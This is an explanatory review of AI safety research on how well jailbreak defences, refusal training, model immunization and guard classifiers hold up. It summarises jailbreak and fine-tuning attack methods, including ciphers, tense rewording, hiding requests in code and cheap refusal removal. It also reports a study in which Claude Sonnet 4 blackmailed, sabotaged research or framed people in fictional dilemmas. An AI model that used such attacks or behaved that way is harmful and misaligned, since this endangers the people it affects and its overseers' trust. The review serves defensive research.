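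The study favoured the attacker by assuming a large computing budget and, in the tests of filters, revealing the filter's confidence score. The researchers were testing whether each defence could be broken, and did not try to measure how hard it was. Even so, automated search succeeded only 69% of the time on a selection of the tasks, while the human competitors collectively succeeded every time. A defence that survives an automated adaptive test may therefore still fail when people try to break it.

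### Frontier models in 2026

More recent models do much better, but unevenly. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from fraud to cybersecurity. An uncensored open model generated the attacks. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five judge models from different companies rated the answer harmful.

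| Share of attempts that succeeded | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises (such as codes and role-play) | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Repeated rewriting after refusals | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not tested |
| Tree search over many rewordings | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

Static disguises almost never worked, while adaptive tree search still succeeded for roughly one request in 20 against Fable 5 and one in 12 against the other two models. The newest of the three was not the most resistant. The gap between the rows is somewhat inflated because each request went through six disguises that counted as separate attempts, while a whole tree search counted as one. Per request, the static rate could be as high as 1.0% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5, still far below the tree search rates.

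The table cannot show whether training on static attacks produced these results, because Franco tested finished models and did not compare different kinds of training. He thinks safety training has largely fixed the weaknesses those attacks exploit, but another part of Anthropic's work could be responsible. His tests also left out the filters and monitoring that a company might add around a model, which would make attacks harder. On the other hand, the judges saw only answers that an earlier scorer had flagged, so some successful attacks may have gone uncounted.

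Fable 5's advantage under tree search also has an odd source, its many empty replies. It returned text for only 56% of the attempts in the tree-search and persuasion tests, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among tree searches that got a response, the success rate was 9.7% against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. An empty reply protects people as well as a refusal does, but the similar rates suggest that Fable 5 was no harder to break than Opus 4.8 when it did respond.

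Static disguises still work, at least partly, on small open models. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Disguised text had the highest success rate of their five kinds of attack, at 62.3%, compared with 7.7% for plain requests. Most of these successes were partial, and their judge rated only 7.1% of the replies to disguised requests as fully harmful. They call the 62.3% figure provisional because a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. Still, a well-known cipher trick may be harmful even though the largest models have learned to refuse it.

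### Repeated tries

A low success rate is not the same as immunity, because an attacker can try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack has a 1% success rate per try, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 tries, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. Reducing the rate to 0.1% helps, but the chance still reaches 63% after 1,000 tries, which a program can make automatically.

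Repeated tries at the same request are rarely independent. On the first past-tense rewording, 57% of requests succeeded against GPT-4o. If every request had the same independent chance each time, more than 98% would have succeeded after five tries and practically all of them after 20. Only 88% had succeeded after 20, and the success rate had begun to level off after about 10. Some requests worked almost immediately, while others kept failing.

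The difference matters a lot when the average is low. Suppose 1% of tries succeed across 100 requests. If every request has a 1% chance per try, about 63 of them will succeed at least once if each is tried 100 times. If one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, only that one will succeed, even after 100 tries each. When developers report only the average, readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

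Franco's results look more like the second case within any one method. About half the successful tree searches against the two Fable models succeeded at the first of three steps, and later steps added progressively less. But an attacker who gets stuck can change methods, and a request that fails with one may succeed with another. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that all 50 requests in a different set succeeded against GPT-4o within 100 tries.

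For a company with many users, the total number of harmful answers does not depend on whether attempts succeed independently of each other. A million attempts at a 1% success rate produce about 10,000 harmful answers, whether these are spread over many requests or concentrated on a few.

### The attacker's cost

One reply is that a defence can be worth having even if a determined attacker can beat it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, compares machine learning with ordinary software. Major operating systems almost certainly still contain flaws that would let a stranger take control of a computer, but finding one is now beyond most attackers. Machine learning systems were often "alarmingly easy" to break at the time, although years of work on image defences had forced attackers to use more sophisticated methods or make larger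 changes to the images.

A lower success rate is especially useful when attackers can't easily keep trying. If a company suspends an account after 20 suspicious requests, an attacker with a 10% chance per try has an 88% chance of succeeding before the suspension, assuming the tries are independent. At 1% per try, the chance is 18%. The attacker could open more accounts, but that takes time and may leave evidence.

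In the Go experiments, adversarial training did increase the computation needed to attack the program. After nine rounds of training, one new attacker used 1,401 GPU-days and still won only 4% of games when the defender had 4,096 search steps per move. At that setting, the original attacker had won 97% of games against the program before adversarial training. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, but finding attacks to train on took 18 times as much as training the defender.

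For language models, the extra computation an attacker needs can be small in absolute terms. Xu and colleagues measured the tokens and time used by attacks on Llama 3 8B. The least demanding method, which hides a request in computer code, used about 900 tokens and took 15 seconds. Repeated rewriting by another model used about 74,000 tokens and took under two minutes. The most demanding method used 444,000 tokens and took 11 minutes. Forcing an attacker to switch from the first method to the last multiplies the number of tokens by about 500, but a hobbyist could still afford the attack.

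Attackers can also share what they find. Prompts that the most resource-intensive method had prepared on one model succeeded 43% of the time, on average, against three other small models. Once somebody publishes a working prompt, others can use it with almost no effort. Making attacks harder to produce therefore protects a model most when attackers must create a new one for each target, or when the developer can block an attack soon after it appears.

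Nasr and colleagues would not call a model secure, at least in the cryptographer's sense, if an attacker could break it with a few days of computing time. That standard is reasonable for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, but it seems too strict for nuisance attacks, and they accept that imperfect filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

### Teaching reasons

If models learn individual attacks too literally, teaching them why a request is harmful might help. The best evidence for this idea concerns models' own misbehaviour rather than jailbreaks. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an Anthropic model could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

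They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This is close to ordinary adversarial training, and it reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. They then generated new answers to the dilemmas with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its ethics and values, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant behaved as well in the new answers as in the old ones, but the new answers explained that behaviour better. Training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

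A third set of training examples looked quite unlike the tests, because a user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Training on this set improved the results as much as training on the largest set of dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. It also gave the best result on a separate, broader audit of misbehaviour, whereas training on the test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in that audit.

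This is good evidence that the right examples can protect a model in situations they do not resemble, but weaker evidence that including reasons makes the difference. When the researchers skipped a final step, in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The unrevised advice also came from a model instructed to follow those principles, so it presumably contained some ethical reasoning too. The quality of the answers may matter as much as whether they include an explanation.

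The tests also had no attacker who revised the dilemmas after each failure. A jailbreaker can invent a respectable purpose for a harmful request, and a model that decides by weighing reasons may be persuaded by bad ones. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly on examples when the problem is a specific jailbreak, and they recommend the broader approach when a test failure is a sign of a wider problem.

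OpenAI's o1 models provide a rough test of the idea on jailbreaks. They reason at length before they answer, and OpenAI trained that reasoning on its usage policies. In Xu and colleagues' tests, o1-mini had the lowest average attack success rate of ten models, at 17%, although one method still succeeded 69% of the time. Past-tense questions succeeded for 84% of requests against o1-mini and 78% against o1-preview, though many of the answers were less useful to an attacker than those from earlier models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that in the successful cases, the model acknowledged in the summary of its reasoning that the request might be harmful, but often answered anyway because the question was about history.

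## Does later training weaken the protection?

Later training often weakens a model's protection, even when the new training data is harmless. Vaccinated people became easier to infect as the years passed, but time alone does not weaken a model's protection. If its weights and settings are unchanged, the model responds to the same attack with the same probabilities a year later.

An unchanged model can still seem to lose its protection. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 that resisted attacks well until a method called CodeAttack succeeded against it in March 2024. That was a failure of breadth, because the same model faced a new attack. Retention fails only when somebody changes the weights, either for another purpose or to remove the protection deliberately.

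### Harmless training data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chatbots on widely used training sets with no harmful purpose. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. Training made one pass through the data. The researchers then made 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the replies for harm from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies that scored 5, the most harmful.

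| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The damage was uneven, but the models consistently became more willing to answer requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but more passes through the data did not always. The researchers suggest that the models may have forgotten some of their safety training, or that training a model to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse.

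The same paper also tested adding harmful requests paired with refusals to the Alpaca data. With 250 of these examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning was 21.8%, compared with 31.8% without them. Adding more soon stopped helping, as the rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000. All of these rates were far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

These were plain requests, so the results show a loss of ordinary refusals rather than of resistance to jailbreaks. *NeST* (2026) measured jailbreaks on ten models that developers had fine-tuned for particular subjects, languages or kinds of reasoning. The average attack success rate was 53.8%, compared with 44.5% for the models they started from. This is a smaller loss, but those models had much less protection to lose. (A repair that adjusted selected neurons then cut the rate to 0.8%.)

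### Why refusals are easy to lose

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests when it wrote its own opening, but to only 2.1% when they started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had already learned that text beginning with a refusal usually continues as one.

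Safety training can therefore succeed by changing only the first few tokens. To check whether it had, the researchers compared the probabilities that the base and safety-trained models gave each token of a harmful answer. The probabilities differed much more for early tokens than for later ones.

The probability of a harmful answer is the product of two others:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

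Suppose that safety training lowers the first probability from 0.7 to 0.01 but leaves the second at 0.9. The probability of a harmful answer, which is their product, falls from 0.63 to 0.009, an excellent test result. If later training then raises the first probability to 0.3, the probability of a harmful answer rises to 0.27. If safety training had also lowered the second probability to 0.1, the probability of a harmful answer would rise only to 0.03.

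Fine-tuning changes the opening tokens of a model's responses the most. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates and to 87.9% after six. Harmless data probably has a similar but slower effect, because nearly every example teaches the model to start by answering.

To test this explanation, they changed the fine-tuning so that it altered the opening tokens less. Their method multiplies the usual training signal for each token by

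w = 2 / (1 + r^β)

where r is the token's current probability divided by its probability before fine-tuning, and β sets the strength of the restraint. At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and training proceeds normally. The researchers set β to 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 for all tokens after the fifth. (The first token had a β of 0.5.) Once training has made a token seven times as likely, w is 0.04 for the third token but 0.90 for the thirtieth. The model can therefore still learn new content but can't easily learn a new way to begin.

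| Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on | Harmful answers, ordinary method | Harmful answers, restrained method | Task score, ordinary method | Task score, restrained method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

On the first two tasks, the restraint preserved most of the refusals with little loss of performance. In mathematics, where fine-tuning had weakened refusals only slightly, it reduced the improvement from fine-tuning by about a quarter. Fine-tuning on harmless data does not always weaken refusals much. On Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, ordinary fine-tuning on the same three tasks raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to at most 2.9%.

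### Making the protection deeper

A developer can also try to make refusals more durable before anyone fine-tunes the model. In the same work, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer often breaks off, after up to 100 tokens, and turns into a refusal. This training reduced how often the model continued a harmful answer when given its first 40 tokens, from 57.0% to 4.5%. The new model also lost less protection than the original when fine-tuned on harmless data, but it remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

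The problem persists in more recent work. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard method of safety training with one that presents the material in stages. It measures how strongly each method suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average was 3.3 for the standard method and 9.0 for the staged one. The improvement held on average across three models, and it made them more resistant to attackers who supply the start of an answer. Deeper suppression should also help the protection survive later training, but resistance to a supplied opening does not show that it does.

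A model may refuse only at the start of an answer even if it can still recognise harm later on. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal numbers partway through harmful answers. When researchers inserted the special tokens that normally mark the start of a reply, those numbers differed clearly between harmful and harmless content, and the difference grew further into the answer. Models therefore seem to have the information they need to refuse late in an answer, although they do not normally use it.

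Another approach begins during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds reflections on safety to that text. After harmless fine-tuning, the model complied with almost no harmful requests. After harmful fine-tuning, its compliance rate stayed low, while the rates of two comparison models rose above 75%. However, the researchers mixed about 30 of each model's original training examples into the new data, and they changed the prompt format for their own model to reduce forgetting. A company that controls the fine-tuning could do both, but an attacker with a copy of the weights would have no reason to.

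Checking the training data for harmful content will not prevent every loss of protection. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines when training a model to answer harmless requests it wrongly refuses also makes it answer harmful ones. A customer might collect such examples just to reduce annoying refusals. Developers must therefore test the model again after each change, and even that gives limited assurance. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), there is still no reliable way to certify that safety is preserved after local fine-tuning, quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory) or distillation (training another model to imitate the first).

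### Learning one attack after another

Defensive training can itself erase earlier protection if a developer trains only on the newest attack. The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on four attacks in turn, using CIFAR-10 photographs. The first attack limited the total change to an image, the second warped the image slightly, the third limited the change to each pixel, and the fourth altered the colours. The table shows the percentage of attacked images that the network classified correctly after each stage.

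| Newest attack in training | Total change | Warping | Change per pixel | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 |
| Warping | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 |
| Change per pixel | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 |
| Recolouring | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 |

The network learned to resist warping and then lost nearly all of that resistance over the next two stages. Its accuracy against the first attack also fell, from 69.7% to 45.5%, but recovered when training moved on to the third attack, per-pixel changes. It probably recovered because the first and third attacks are similar, so training on one also helps against the other. How much a network forgets therefore depends on which attack comes next.

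Dai and colleagues reduced the forgetting by adding a penalty to the loss. The penalty grows with the distance an attack can move the network's output scores (the numbers it uses to choose a class) from their values for the original image. It rests on this inequality, which holds with high probability:

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M(d₁ + d₂) + D

L₁ and L₂ are the average losses under two attacks, with L₁ the larger. The distances d₁ and d₂ are the furthest each attack can move the scores, averaged over the images. M is the limit on how quickly the loss can change as the scores move, and D accounts for the limited number of images. If neither attack can move the scores far, the network must do about equally well against both. Training that shortens the distance for a new attack can therefore help preserve resistance to an old one, though the inequality does not guarantee that the network does well against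 either.

With the penalty, accuracy against the first attack fell only from 69.8% to 62.2% when the model learned to resist warping. But accuracy against warping still fell from 61.5% to 25.8% by the last stage. Revisiting old attacks helped more. In one version, the researchers drew each batch's attack from all those known so far, favoring the ones that caused the most errors. They measured accuracy when the attacker could use whichever of the four attacks worked best on each image. Accuracy was 2.5% after training on only the newest attack at each stage, 19.2% with the penalty added, 29.4% with old attacks included, and 34.9% with both.

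Training a new network on all four attacks from the start gave 37.4%, but took 61 hours instead of 27. On the other two image collections, starting again also gave better results than repeated fine-tuning. *Defense without Forgetting* (2024), another study of images, found that networks trained on one attack after another consistently lost resistance they had gained earlier, whatever the order or length of the sequence. Going from harder attacks to easier ones seemed to cause more forgetting than the reverse. Even versions of the same attack that differed only in strength could interfere with one another.

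There is much less evidence from language models. Wang and colleagues trained a model over two rounds against an attacker that kept improving. To reduce forgetting, they retrained the original model in each round on the successful attacks they had collected. At the start, CodeAttack, which hides requests in computer code, succeeded 68.5% of the time, and none of five other known attacks succeeded more than 4% of the time. After the second round, all six failed every time. This suggests that a developer can add new protection without losing the old, but the experiment can't show how much the model would have forgotten if each round had started from the previous round's model.

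The KataGo and agent experiments described earlier do not settle this either, because neither directly compared a model's resistance to old attacks before and after it trained on new ones.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has trained each production model since GPT-5.2 against increasingly strong attacking models. A model trained this way could do well against the latest attacker and still have lost its resistance to an older attack. To find out, a developer has to keep the old attacks and run them again.

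### Training against a simulated attacker

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it to remove its refusals, and this takes very little data. In 2023, Qi and colleagues did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten harmful examples and spending less than $0.20. A hundred examples raised the share of requests that received the most harmful kind of reply from 1.8% to 91.8%. A company running such a service can inspect the data, add refusals to it or use a restrained training method. When the researchers added 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples, the share was 23.0%. But nobody can impose these measures on a person training a downloaded copy.

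Model immunization alters a model's weights before release. It uses the same min-max idea as adversarial training, but its simulated attacker fine-tunes the model instead of altering an input. The developer works out what harmful fine-tuning would do to the model, then changes the weights to make that fine-tuning less effective. Repeating these steps should make the model hard to train for the harmful purpose.

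*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) sets out four conditions for a successful defence. The model must resist harmful training, remain good at its ordinary tasks, and resist harmful data that the developer did not use. Ideally, it should also remain easy to train for harmless purposes, because otherwise honest users would have a reason to undo the defence. Resistance is strong if no amount of harmful training can push the model past a chosen level of harm, and weak if doing so takes more training than the attacker has the resources for.

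### Immunization against a different attacker

The four immunization methods that Li and colleagues tested all faced attackers that differed from the simulated one. Two of the methods, IMMA and CLAMP, were meant to stop an image generator from learning to imitate a particular artist. The researchers fine-tuned protected and unprotected copies of the generator on the work of five artists and measured how closely the results matched each style. They expressed the protection as

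100 × (U − U*) / U

where U is the similarity that the unprotected copy reached and U* is the similarity that the protected one reached. If the unprotected copy scores 0.8 and the protected one 0.6, the protection is 25. Zero means that immunization made no difference, and a negative number means that the protected copy learned the style better. The table averages the published results over the five artists, using the most effective change of each type that the researchers report in their main results.

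| What the attacker changed | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| Training data | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Learning rate | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Starting weights | 8.1 | 9.6 |

The change to the starting weights left the model's outputs exactly the same, so testing the released model in the usual way would have revealed no difference. But fine-tuning it removed more than half of the protection on average. A third method, MIMA, protects several artists at once, but its average protection fell from 20.8 to −5.3 when the attacker changed the learning rate.

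Some protection survived. CLAMP's score for the artist Kelly McKernan fell only from 37.2 to 31.9 after the combined changes to the data. The fourth method, CONDNUM, makes it harder to train an image classifier on chosen subjects. When the training images were altered, its protection fell from 21.0 to −2.3 on one collection of car photographs but only from 35.6 to 26.6 on another.

This probably happens because the methods block a particular training run rather than the skill itself. IMMA's changes to the weights, for example, responded far more strongly to the protected artist's name than to other artists' names, although the name is not what makes the style recognisable. Li and colleagues tried to correct this by immunizing the model with five differently worded descriptions instead of one. When the attacker used another description, the average protection was 8.8, compared with 9.1 before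 the correction. Immunizing with the attacker's own learning rate did not restore the protection either.

The researchers also tested CLAMP on three small language models with between 1.5 and 2 billion weights. After the kind of harmful fine-tuning that the defence was designed to resist, the protected models gave harmful answers to between 0.6% and 4.8% of requests, depending on the model and the judge. When the training data was chosen to defeat the defence, the rate rose to between 59.8% and 82.3%.

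The low rates make the original protection look better than it was. For one model and judge, the published figures imply that the anticipated attack produced only about 6% harmful answers without immunization, compared with 1.2% with it. Immunization did not help against the stronger attack, which used the redesigned data and produced 57.8% harmful answers without immunization and 59.8% with it. It did help against a moderately effective attack that altered the data using the best of many random changes, reducing harmful answers from 25.2% to 14.3%.

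These experiments used small or fairly old models, and only one of the four methods was tried on language. They don't prove that immunization is impossible, but they do show that a developer can't rely on a test in which the attacker behaves as expected.

### Raising the cost of removal

Defenders of these methods can reply that protection doesn't have to be permanent to be useful. Weak resistance, as Rosati and colleagues define it, succeeds if removing the protection would exceed the attacker's budget. In 2023, Qi and colleagues similarly argued that no measure would be perfect but that each would make misuse more expensive. Even a modest obstacle could stop someone who can follow published instructions but can't work out why they fail.

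The argument depends on how much the defence raises the attacker's cost. Removing GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals cost less than $0.20, so a defence that made this a thousand times as expensive would still keep the cost under $200. The changes that defeated immunization were also inexpensive, and some needed no access to the model's internal calculations. Immunization could add at most roughly the cost of training a comparable model from scratch, since an attacker who can afford that doesn't need the protected one.

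Attackers can publish the altered weights for others to use, as they do with working prompts. Making the protection harder to remove therefore helps most when few people have both the skill and the motive to remove it, or when a delay gives others time to prepare. It helps less with a popular model, because only one of its many users has to succeed.

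## Does repeated exposure keep protection up to date?

Repeated rounds of attack and repair can keep a system protected against attacks its developer knows about, and they have made some systems much harder to break. But skilled testers still find new attacks that work, so the process has no clear stopping point. A developer who retrains a model is usually responding to an attack that has changed, whereas the smallpox virus was much the same when Germany revaccinated schoolchildren as it had been at their first vaccination.

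In each round, the developer finds an attack that works, generates variants of it, trains the system on them and tests it again. The variants matter because training on a single example may block little more than its exact wording. The test should include old attacks, in case the system has lost its resistance to them.

Successful attacks will become harder to find with each round of adversarial training if the gains accumulate, but not if each round only fixes the most recently discovered weakness. In that case, the developer is only maintaining the model's current level of protection.

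### Learning from one example

Most research on jailbreaks has tried to build a model that resists all of them from the start. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) instead proposed watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each kind soon after it appears. They assumed that a developer could recognise a successful jailbreak, but only after the model had answered.

The researchers tested the idea on six kinds of jailbreak, including writing the request in a cipher and leading the model towards a forbidden subject over several messages. They gave the defences only a few successful examples of each kind. A language model then summarised the trick in each example and applied it to other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per kind.

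The researchers tried five ways of using these variants to protect GPT-4o and two small open models. The most effective was to fine-tune a guard model, a separate model that blocks prompts that look like attacks. After training on one example of each kind of attack, the guard cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, and of unfamiliar variants by 93.6%. It blocked hardly any more harmless prompts than before.

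Much of this success came from the generated variants. When the guard trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, 12% of attacks succeeded on average, compared with about 1.3% when it had the full set. Another defence, which used a language model to write text-matching rules, also did well on familiar attacks but weakened much more than the guard did on unfamiliar ones.

The unfamiliar variants were fairly close relatives of the attacks used in training. For example, the guard trained on requests in a Caesar cipher or in numerical character codes, and then faced requests in Morse code. Nobody revised the attacks to get past the retrained guard, and there was only one round. The experiment shows that a developer can quickly train a guard to block known attacks and some similar ones. It doesn't show whether a system would be harder to break after ten rounds than after one.

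The developer's response speed also matters. Suppose attackers need 30 days to find a new jailbreak, the developer needs 3 days to notice and block it, and the attackers then start again. They have a working jailbreak for 3 days in every 33, or 9% of the time. The developer could bring this below 5% either by responding twice as fast or by making jailbreaks take twice as long to find. Only the longer search would mean that protection had accumulated, since responding faster is just better upkeep.

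Even a short gap may be too long if a single answer could do great harm. Peng and colleagues think rapid response is better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges, or to attackers who try a jailbreak on something minor before using it for something dangerous.

### Guard models

A guard model is separate from the main model and can screen prompts, answers or both. The developer can retrain it without changing the main model's weights, and so without risking the main model's other abilities. The developer can also train a new guard on every attack collected so far, which should reduce forgetting. But a guard only works on a system the developer controls, because someone who has downloaded the main model's weights can run that model without a guard.

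Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained classifiers to guard Anthropic's models, using a written list of permitted and forbidden content that they call a constitution. For example, the list permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbids explaining how to purify restricted ones. A model without safety training wrote both permitted and forbidden requests and answers. The researchers then translated and paraphrased these, disguised them as known jailbreaks, and added new attacks from automated red teaming. To cover a new danger, they could edit the list and generate new training data.

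One guard model was trained to check the prompt, and another to check the answer as the main model generated it. After each token, the second guard estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and stopped the answer if the estimate passed a set threshold.

In the first large test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, for prizes of up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions on a subject. The test had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and nobody found a strategy that got answers to all ten. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product.

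Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports a test of 10,000 generated jailbreaks on a model with and without the new guards. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the guards and 4.4% of the time with them. Refusals of ordinary users rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

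The test attacks included tricks that the researchers had kept out of training, so the guards could block some kinds of attack they hadn't seen. But the attacks were fixed in advance. A public demonstration in February 2025 let attackers adapt as they tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. None got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

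Anthropic left the guards unchanged throughout the week, so the demonstration measured how long the protection from one round of training would last without repairs. Participants had one advantage over real attackers, because an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough. A real attacker might have to try out the instructions to learn that.

### Repairing the guards

Further testing exposed two general weaknesses in these guards. Attackers could scatter a harmful question through a longer text so that the prompt guard detected only harmless fragments. They could also have the model answer in code words, which the answer guard could not interpret because it was never given the question.

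In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two guards with one that reads the answer together with the question. This addresses a whole class of attacks, whereas training on each new set of code words would not. The new guard also needed 50% more computing power, so they added a smaller guard to screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to the larger one.

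In the final version, a probe does the first screening. The probe is a linear classifier that scores the internal numbers the main model has already produced for each token, so it takes almost no extra computation. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. If the average is high enough, the larger guard reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

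final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × guard score

About 5.5% of traffic reached the larger guard. The table compares the four systems. A serious breach is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious breaches | Attempts | Breaches per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (old system = 100) |
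|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer guards | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One guard reading both | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small guard, then larger guard | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then larger guard | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system had the lowest breach rate after an estimated 1,736 hours of human red teaming, but testers breached it only once, which is too few breaches to measure a rate well. At the old system's rate, they would have found about 3.7 breaches on average in the same number of attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer systems together had 8 breaches in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. This is better evidence of progress, although the main models, questions and prize rules differed between tests.

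The saving in computation is much clearer. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computation. It also says refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from the 0.38% published in 2025 to 0.05%. The fall is only about a third when measured against the old system in the table, which refused 0.073% of traffic.

None of the paid testers found a universal jailbreak for the final system. However, Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the prize programme had found universal jailbreaks for the version with two guards in sequence, with considerable effort and automated tools.

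In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks. UK AISI believes it was the first automated attack to defeat Constitutional Classifiers, and it also defeated the input guard on OpenAI's GPT-5. The announcement refers to the classifiers that had withstood 3,700 hours of human attacks, so it is not evidence that the newer system failed. It does show how a fixed defence can become less effective as attacks improve, since success in the 2025 demonstration had depended on skilled, patient people and a year later a program could do it.

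A breach can also be less useful to the attacker than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that disguised both the question and the answer. With no disguise, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. If a defence leaves only attacks that make the model this much worse, it still limits what attackers gain when they succeed. But one attack reduced accuracy much less than the other, so somebody may find a disguise that reduces it even less.

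### What developers report

Developers now describe defence against prompt injection as a continuing process. OpenAI's rapid response loop is one example. The plan is sensible, but only measurements can show how well it is working.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results published by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with 10 attempts and 63% with 100, well below the 99% expected if each of the 100 attempts had an independent 4.7% chance of success. Rival models from Google and OpenAI did worse, with rates as high as 92%.

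A model can set a record on one benchmark but differ little from earlier models on others. Anthropic's later Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark, but Anthropic describes the model's resistance to malicious attacks on agents as broadly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and an earlier Mythos model. It scored between those two models on coding and computer-use safety tests.

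OpenAI reports a larger improvement against jailbreaks. On its own set of cyberattack requests disguised as jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share not refused fell nearly fivefold. OpenAI credits new training techniques.

OpenAI makes the broader claim that Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks", based on these offline tests and on a programme of internal and external attacks and repairs. The refusal figures support the claim for cyberattack requests, but how far they apply to new attacks depends on how OpenAI built the test. If the test consists mainly of jailbreaks already used on earlier models, a high score shows that OpenAI has fixed known weaknesses, which is useful but easier than resisting new attacks.

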